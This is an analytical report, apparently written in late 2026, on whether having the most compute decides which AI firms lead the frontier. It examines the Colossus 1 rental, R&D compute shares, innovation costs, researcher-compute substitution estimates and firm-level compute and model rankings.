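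The best evidence from a rich firm comes from the Colossus site, now called Colossus 1. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates at the equivalent of 276,000 H100 chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had been unable to make the site work for its own Grok models. Communication with two other sites more than 10 miles away was delayed, the network was ageing, and the chips were of different generations.

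Tom's Hardware, citing the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, says Colossus had roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s, because xAI had installed whatever chips it could get as quickly as possible. Such a mixture hurts training more than serving users. In training, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at each step, while users' requests can go to separate groups of chips that don't wait for each other. Building Colossus so quickly may therefore have made it worse for training later models.

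Another explanation for the deal is that renting out the site was good business. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, while Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $12.9 billion. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Grok had too few users to need all the capacity. The site had also been suitable for training at one point, since xAI trained Grok 3 there when the site had 100,000 chips of a single type.

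Still, xAI had money, chips and a reputation for setting them up well, and it seems to have got much less out of them than its rivals did. This suggests that a rich firm can't buy this skill as easily as it buys chips. Such a firm can probably acquire the skill in time, though, and SpaceX's newer sites use chips of a single generation. Until then, it can make up for some of the waste by buying more chips. At 11% utilization, a firm needs 3.6 times as many chips to match a rival at 40%, which it can afford only if the rival isn't already spending nearly as much.

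## Whether good ideas can make up for less compute

A firm with fewer chips is less able to find out which of its ideas are good. Scale-dependent innovations help little in small models, and in the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier, the recipe that did better in a long run did worse in a short one. Compute therefore affects the quality of a firm's methods as well as the size of the models it trains.

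### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) went to final training runs, the ones that produced released models. The comparison gives an idea of how much testing AI firms do. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

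| Firm | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax by about 15 to one on final training runs but by about 41 to one on everything else. Comparing only the training compute of their released models would greatly understate OpenAI's advantage in research.

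"Everything else" includes generating synthetic data (training material that AI models write) and training unreleased models, as well as experiments. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the split would be more even in FLOP than in dollars.

The estimates are also rough. The Chinese firms disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares, but Denain and Wu inferred the cost of final runs from each model's FLOP, a guess at utilization and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over.

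The Allen Institute for AI has better data because it measured its own GPU-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the institute's Olmo 3 models took 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting synthetic data. Experiments, failed runs and other development work used 82% of this, up from about half in an earlier project. The paper attributes the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pre-training and more than 90% for every stage of post-training.

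Research compute can grow even while final training runs shrink. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

New ideas seem to take more compute to develop than familiar ones. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used logs of 3,534 training runs to study the development of Moshi, a speech model from the AI lab Kyutai. Moshi starts from a language model of fairly standard design, and developing that model took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training run. The main speech model, which worked in a new way, took about 40 times as much as its final run.

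If two firms with equal budgets faced those ratios, the firm with the standard design could afford a final run about six times as large. The other firm's new design would have to be about six times as efficient to break even on its first model, though later models could reuse the design at much lower cost. We can't infer a frontier lab's ratios from one small speech project, but exploration is clearly expensive, and a poorer firm has to pay for it out of a smaller budget.

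None of this proves that discoveries need so much compute. Firms may run experiments because they have the chips for them, and researchers with fewer chips might choose their experiments more carefully.

### What it takes to discover an innovation

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the compute used to make particular discoveries, to see whether governments could slow AI progress by restricting compute. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for every model trained for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware, because some techniques take little calculation to test but need many chips at once.

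| Innovation | What it is | Compute used (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | A network design that relies on attention | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | A simpler way to rescale numbers inside a network | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | A faster way to calculate attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | A way to spread a model's training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

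One H100 running at 40% utilization could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in a little over a day. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the results are as good.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been impossible if nobody had been able to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half, but the Transformer would have been possible under either limit. He concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably wouldn't slow it much in rival countries.

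This is the best evidence that a poor firm can come up with good methods, but it leaves out much of the compute involved. Barnett counted only published experiments, and most experiments are never published. At Kyutai, the final runs and the tests for Moshi's paper took about 15% of the compute, so his method would have missed the rest. He also left out later tests of whether an innovation still helps in bigger models, as well as post-training and the secret methods of closed firms. He points out that his totals are a lower limit on the compute researchers used but not on what they needed, because they could have used less.

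The count also gives every innovation equal weight. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling may account for a large share of the measured gains, so losing half of the innovations could mean losing much less or much more than half of the progress, depending on whether those two are among them.

Discoveries are also getting more expensive. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold per year, while computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is only 1/300 of a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute could easily run one such experiment, but the leader could try ten times as many ideas.

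### Three ways to keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at firms that have much less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A poorer firm could try to make up for such a gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI judges each approach by whether it helps the poorer firm much more than the richer one, because if both firms become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute is still tenfold.

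Inventing is the only approach of the three that could put the poorer firm ahead. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek's researchers have found some good ones. A poorer firm may also take more risks, since a failed idea costs less in a small training run. But richer firms can run more experiments, benefit more from innovations that work better at larger scale, and pay more for talent. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. It thinks invention is more likely to favour the richer firms.

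Other teams clearly do copy good ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They seem to have used about half as much compute, though their program scored 80% on one measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months.

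Still, a firm that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, the leader's effective compute would roughly double in that time. Richer firms can also copy poorer ones, especially poorer firms that publish their models. If copying let a firm skip most experiments, poorer firms should spend a much larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than richer ones do. Denain and Wu found some sign of this at MiniMax but little at Z.ai.

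Training on a rival's outputs passes Epoch AI's test, because the leader has no better model to learn from. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. On a mathematics benchmark, this improved results as much as increasing pre-training compute by orders of magnitude. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the gain was equivalent to only severalfold more compute. Epoch AI guesses that the efficiency gain across a broad range of abilities is also severalfold, but calls the evidence patchy.

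Training a small model on a stronger model's outputs doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens were enough for DeepSeek's smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a small model can learn only so much this way. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the largest of the models trained on its outputs scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%. Such models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks. The leader can also keep its best model private. A firm that wants strong reasoning probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

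Suppose training on a rival's outputs makes a firm four times as efficient. A tenfold gap in compute then becomes a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute, and by the lag formula the firm with less compute is still about four months behind, instead of ten.

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that a company with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. It admits that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the result.

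### The case for the poorer firm

The conclusion depends heavily on the gap being tenfold. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. A fourfold gain from training on a rival's outputs would cancel that, at least while the rival's best models were available. So a better-equipped Chinese lab has a decent chance of keeping up, by the same argument that makes Z.ai look hopelessly outspent.

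The history of invention is also weaker evidence for the importance of compute than it seems. Barnett's figures support Sutskever's point that the Transformer's inventors did not need an enormous computer. Epoch AI concedes that inventors may not have needed much compute, but still considers it significant that they worked for firms that had plenty. One explanation is that rich firms employ more of the best researchers. That would give rich firms an advantage, but it gives no reason to think that a poorer firm with equally good researchers would fail.

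Researchers can also learn more from each experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests ways around a compute shortage, including better extrapolation from small experiments, experiments that use less compute, and kinds of research that rely less on compute or need no experiments. Marin's forecast shows that researchers can extrapolate from runs 1/300 the size of the real one. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI model acting as a researcher needed less compute for experiments when it thought more, although thinking also uses compute.

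Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key crux is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, a firm with less compute can find them with cheap tests on small models, but if researchers can recognise them only in large models, the firm with more compute keeps its advantage.

Better experiments don't necessarily pass Epoch AI's test, because the richer firm can run them too. They would help the poorer firm more if its rival were running out of ideas worth testing, since the rival's extra chips would then add little. Sutskever's remark that there are more companies than ideas suggests a similar shortage, but OpenAI's growing R&D budget suggests that the company still sees many ideas worth testing.

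### Trading researchers against compute

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

F = (0.5 × K^r + 0.5 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is research output.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

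If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5.)

Suppose a firm has 1 unit of compute and 10 researchers. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or 1.82. If σ is 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.33. The table shows how output changes if the firm doubles one input and keeps the other fixed.

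| Elasticity | Output at first | With twice the compute | With twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 5.24 | 7.49 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, this firm has far more researchers than it has compute for, so hiring ten more hardly helps. If the elasticity is 2, hiring is the better choice.

A rival that also has 10 researchers, but has 10 units of compute, would have an output of 10 at any elasticity. If σ is 2, the firm with less compute can match that output with about 28 researchers, or with 10 who are each 2.8 times as productive as the rival's. If σ is 0.5, it can never match the rival, because its output would stay below 2 even with unlimited researchers.

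An elasticity just under 1 is less restrictive in theory, but it doesn't help the poorer firm much in practice. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case where r is −0.2, so σ is about 0.83. Unlimited research labour could then make progress about 30 times as fast, but the poorer firm would need about 800 researchers to match the rival in the example above.

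### Two conflicting estimates

How far compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established", according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between compute and staff when one becomes relatively cheaper. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a firm minimizing its costs should raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. Whitfill and Wu used figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

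The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was estimated at 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with another. An elasticity of 2.58 makes them good substitutes. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

The model that gave 2.58 uses raw compute as its input, while the one that gave −0.10 uses frontier experiments, meaning the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. The prices of these inputs can move in opposite directions. If the price of compute halves while frontier training runs become ten times as large, a frontier experiment costs five times as much.

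Over the period, firms spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This can be interpreted in opposite ways, depending on what firms need. If they need raw compute, they bought more as it became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace staff. If they need frontier experiments, they spent more despite the rising price of each experiment, presumably because their researchers could not do without them.

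Barnett's figures suggest that the truth is somewhere between the raw-compute model and the frontier-experiment model. The compute behind published innovations grew about 2.5-fold per year, while frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold. So experiments got bigger, which the raw-compute model leaves out, but they grew more slowly than the largest models, whereas the frontier-experiment model assumes that they keep pace.

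Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu say their other checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. It was 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when they used only data from 2020 onwards. The frontier-experiment estimate stayed near or below zero throughout.

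The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm's research compute was always one third of its training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since some of what OpenAI calls training may be experiments. The size of the ratio would not matter if it were constant, because it would drop out of the calculation. But at the Allen Institute, development compute rose from about the same amount as final runs to 4.6 times as much. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio has changed a lot, the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong, because it is based on a fixed number of such experiments.

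*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu later helped write, calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI firms give their teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute, then compare their progress. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

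### What researchers say they lack

In an older survey, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked American AI researchers something similar, but mostly people outside the leading firms. The survey ran in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results.

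When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of survey respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. These ratings are weak evidence of what respondents lacked, because people can think talent is vital and already have enough of it. How they would spend more money is better evidence. If their project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

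When asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that compute had, a larger share than for any other factor. Only 40% strongly agreed that compute would drive progress over the next decade, while 53% strongly agreed that better algorithms would.

About two thirds of respondents worked in universities, and many were in fields such as robotics, where a project may need few chips. Gelles and colleagues found that people who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough and were more likely to change their plans for lack of it. Researchers at frontier firms are much more like this minority of heavy users than like the average respondent. The survey is good evidence that most AI research in 2022 needed people more than chips, but we can learn little from it about OpenAI or DeepSeek.

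There is little newer evidence of this kind. In Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, 15% of respondents named compute and other resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, while 30% named the limitations of human feedback. Prolific sells human feedback, and safety work may need less compute than building a frontier model.

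## Whether the firms with the most compute are ahead

The most direct test of the claim about firms is to compare models whose developers used different amounts of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers have methods that others lack or simply use more compute. (Thompson also co-wrote *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*.)

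### A study of 809 models

For each model, the researchers took its score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge and reasoning, and estimated its training compute in FLOP as 6 × parameters × tokens. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = b₀ + b × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

- y is the score, as a fraction, after a correction for lucky guesses.
- C is training compute.
- b₀ is a constant, and b is the gain from ten times the compute.
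- The period term covers methods that the whole field had by the time of release.
- The developer term is a developer's advantage over small developers with the same compute in the same period.
- The model term is whatever remains.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The fitted b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

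To turn a developer term into an efficiency multiplier, we divide it by b and raise 10 to the result. Microsoft's term is 1.407, so its multiplier is 10^(1.407/0.789), or about 61. The table lists the multipliers for other developers. The ranges extend one standard error either side of each estimate, assuming b is exact.

| Developer | Efficiency multiplier compared with small developers | Range |
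|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61 | 47–78 |
| xAI | 13 | 1.5–118 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1.4–79 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.3–60 |
| Google | 6 | 3.5–11 |
| Meta | 5 | 2.1–11 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.2–4.4 |

Developers clearly differ in efficiency, since Microsoft's range lies far above DeepSeek's. But the ranges for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too wide to show which of the three used compute best. Microsoft's place at the top is also less impressive than it looks, because Mertens and colleagues find the biggest advantages among smaller models, and because the developer term includes the benefit of learning from a larger "teacher" model, whose training compute they do not count.

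Models from the same developer vary nearly as much. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap arises because a model tuned for one purpose may do badly on a general test, and some presumably comes from errors in the compute estimates.

### What the 80–90% refers to

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Across the whole sample, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The developer's identity accounts for another 14%, and 47% remains unexplained.

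The higher figure comes from splitting up the score of the best model in a given period. The best model was Meta's Llama 2 in the first period, at 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, at 84.6%. Compute's share of the score was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two models. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the developers 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

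These two models came out more than a year and a half apart, and the researchers estimate that the later one used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Shared progress made training only 7.5 times as efficient over that period, so compute was bound to be the largest factor.

Rivals differ much less in compute at a single date. At the end of 2025, the five American labs that Epoch AI tracks were within a factor of three of each other in total compute. By the equation, tripling compute would raise a score from 80% to about 85%. When the researchers fitted the equation to only the larger models from major developers, b fell to 0.47, which would make the new score 83% instead. A firm could get the same gain by using methods three times as efficient.

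Mertens and colleagues conclude that a firm is unlikely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. Their result shows that a firm still training with Llama 2's budget in 2025 would have been far behind. But their conclusion requires evidence that the firm with the most compute in 2025 had the best model that year, which their result does not provide.

The frontier result also depends on compute figures that OpenAI never published. The researchers took estimates for 16 models, mostly closed ones, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, including about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is 13 times the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used earlier in this report for a leading model of 2026. If GPT-4.5 used only 3 × 10^26 FLOP, compute rose about 380-fold, and at the same b it would account for about 2.0 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer explain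 the whole rise. When the researchers dropped all 16 models, scaling remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

They also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while thinking. With those models included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The omission matters more now than it did in March 2025, when the data end, because reinforcement learning has since produced many of the gains. In one example from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss after pre-training than o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3.

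### The firms in late 2026

A firm can rank high or low depending on whether one counts the compute it owns, the compute its AI lab uses or the compute that goes into a particular model. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI chips, according to clawdbytes (2026), a blog that summarises AI research, but many of those chips serve cloud customers or recommend content. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all the compute they use.

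Epoch AI estimates how much compute each lab uses, whether or not the lab owns it, and expresses it as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. For OpenAI, it starts from the power that the company says its chips draw. It then converts that power into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia sold each year, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. For Google and Meta, it has to guess how much of the parent company's capacity goes to the AI lab, so the ranges for those estimates are wide.

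The evidence on how the firms' models compare comes from several sources. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter issue comparing Anthropic and OpenAI, gives their models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes the market positions of Google, Meta and Amazon, which are only a rough guide to how good their models are. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* covers the Chinese firm Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on cybersecurity tasks.

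| Firm | Who owns the chips | Compute its AI lab used, December 2025 (90% range) | Standing of its models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly cloud companies | 1.74 million H100s (1.25–2.19) | About 174 on Epoch AI's index |
| Google | Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | One of three firms that dominated the frontier until recently |
| Anthropic | Mostly cloud companies | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | About 174 on Epoch AI's index |
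| Meta | Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Little weight in the market |
| SpaceX (xAI) | SpaceX, which rents some out | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Elon Musk |
| Amazon | Amazon, which rents much out | No estimate | Relies heavily on other firms' models |
| Z.ai | Not known | No estimate | 6–7 months behind closed models on cybersecurity tasks |

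The three labs that used the most compute are also the three with the strongest position in models. This fits the claim that the firms with the most compute lead, but five labs is a small sample. If compute had nothing to do with success, the leading three would still be the three biggest users one time in ten by chance. The estimated range for Meta's compute also overlaps Anthropic's, so Meta may have been third. And Epoch AI chose these five because they were among the top developers, which leaves out any firm that bought a lot of compute and didn't become one.

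Within the leading group, compute does not predict the order. OpenAI used about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic, and their best public models scored the same 11 months later. This doesn't refute the claim that the firms with the most compute are ahead. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag formula gives OpenAI a lead of less than two months, which one new release could hide.

The gap in compute for research and training was probably even smaller. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic was projected to spend $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, which puts training at about 60% of the total. Applying those shares to the chips in the table gives OpenAI 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and training and Anthropic about 720,000, a ratio of 1.2. A firm with fewer users can put a larger share of its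 chips into improving its models, though that share may fall if better models attract more users.

Epoch AI's chip estimates are also a year old, and Anthropic has been catching up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly $17 billion, 2.5 times Anthropic's projected $6.8 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Epoch AI also mentions outside forecasts that give each company 5–6 gigawatts of capacity. So the two firms may have tied in November 2026 simply because their compute had become similar.

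Announced deals are a worse measure, because they cover compute that a firm will receive over many years, not compute it used to train its existing models. Forlini (2026) reported from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. A month later, Parekh reported commitments of $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI.

### How much compute went into Claude

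AI firms usually keep their models' training compute secret. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have an estimate at all. By the lag formula, a factor of 30 in compute is equivalent to 15 months of progress. The leading firms are much less than 15 months apart, so estimates of training compute are too imprecise to rank them.

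Radar Digital reported on 6 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and credited the statement to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Two days earlier, Kaplan had published the firm's pre-training losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread, quotes the release as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

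Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same statement on 4 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that some of the models under 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but admitted it cannot see their data.

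"Most" models may not include the best ones. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also sold shares to the public only weeks earlier and has an interest in looking efficient. But even as a loose upper limit, the figure is informative, because a run of 10^26 FLOP is small for any of the five American labs. Here is how long each would need with all the chips in the table:

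| Lab | Utilization | Time to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 1.7 days |
| Anthropic | 40% | 2.4 days |
| Meta | 40% | 2.9 days |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 40% | 4.7 days |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 11% | 17 days |

No firm gives all its chips to one run, but each of these firms could train a model of that size within a few months on a modest share of its chips. If some frontier models needed no more compute than this, a lack of compute for the final run did not keep Meta or SpaceX out of the lead. Their disadvantage must then lie in their methods or in how much compute they had for finding them. McCandlish doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and he still considers compute an important foundation for AI research.

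Loss is no better a way to rank firms. Kaplan notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different collections of text, so their figures can't show which firm is ahead.

### Whether the model or the money came first

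Even if compute and success matched perfectly, good models might have brought in the money for compute instead of the other way round.

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was spending somewhat less than some rivals, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In April OpenAI was telling investors that compute was its advantage over Anthropic. But Anthropic's customer base was growing rapidly. Its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By the end of July it had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August.

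Anthropic then got more compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, which was also investing in Anthropic. Parekh's *AI*, another issue of the newsletter, describes how Anthropic made the deal for Colossus 1 in May, when Amodei was saying that rapid growth had greatly increased the need for compute. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its listing in November and a private sale of shares, and some of that money will presumably pay for more chips.

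Financing sometimes came before revenue, however. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counts nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and finds that borrowers arranged much of it before revenue jumped. Lenders were betting on what Anthropic would earn, perhaps because its models were already good. Good models may therefore have led to more compute rather than the other way round, but revenue alone doesn't explain the borrowing.

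Comparing the compute firms had in December 2025 with the models they released in 2026 is a little fairer than comparing compute and models in the same month, because the success of a 2026 model cannot have paid for chips that were already running in 2025. But a firm that had good models in 2024 could raise money for chips in 2025 and still have good models in 2026 because of its researchers. With only a few firms and a few years of data, no statistical method can separate the effect of compute from the effect of good researchers.

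Pejic writes that cash "often translates linearly to model quality" at the frontier, and he expects Anthropic and Google to pull away from OpenAI because they have better access to it. The scaling law has diminishing returns, so "linearly" is too strong. Parekh, writing eight days earlier, also described the frontier as a race between two firms, but named Anthropic and OpenAI.

SpaceX and Meta are more useful cases for judging whether buying compute puts a firm ahead, because much of their money came from businesses other than selling AI models. They could therefore pay for compute without first having a leading model.

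### SpaceX and the largest data centre

SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). That month, the International Business Times UK reported that Musk had called xAI's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

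xAI owned the biggest site but did not have the best model, and Musk had every reason to say that it did. On its own, this looks like a counterexample, but Epoch AI's figures put xAI last of the five labs in the compute it actually used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 2.8 times as much, which is worth a lead of four to five months by the lag formula. On that measure, the claim about firms would predict that xAI would be somewhat behind, about as it was.

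SpaceX also rents capacity to its competitors. Epoch AI names Anthropic and Google as customers, and clawdbytes says that Anthropic's deal covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The chips Anthropic rents add to its own compute rather than xAI's, so the size of Colossus 2 greatly overstates the compute that went into Grok.

The rentals are hard to reconcile with the claim that more compute reliably puts a firm ahead. If it did, a firm that wanted to lead would keep its chips and perhaps rent more from others. SpaceX instead judged some of its compute to be worth more rented to a rival than kept for its own use. The explanations for the Colossus 1 deal, such as technical trouble and rental income, may apply here too. In October 2026 SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026) attributes to its AI business.

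Amazon made a similar choice on a larger scale. According to Parekh's breakdown of a draft of Anthropic's filing, the company's planned purchases include $110 billion of cloud services from Amazon, $111 billion from Google and $31 billion from Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft can afford compute, but Pejic says that both rely heavily on other firms' models. Both earn money from AI whichever firm leads, so they haven't tried as hard as they could to build the best models themselves. Owning the most compute is therefore a poor guide to which firms have the best models.

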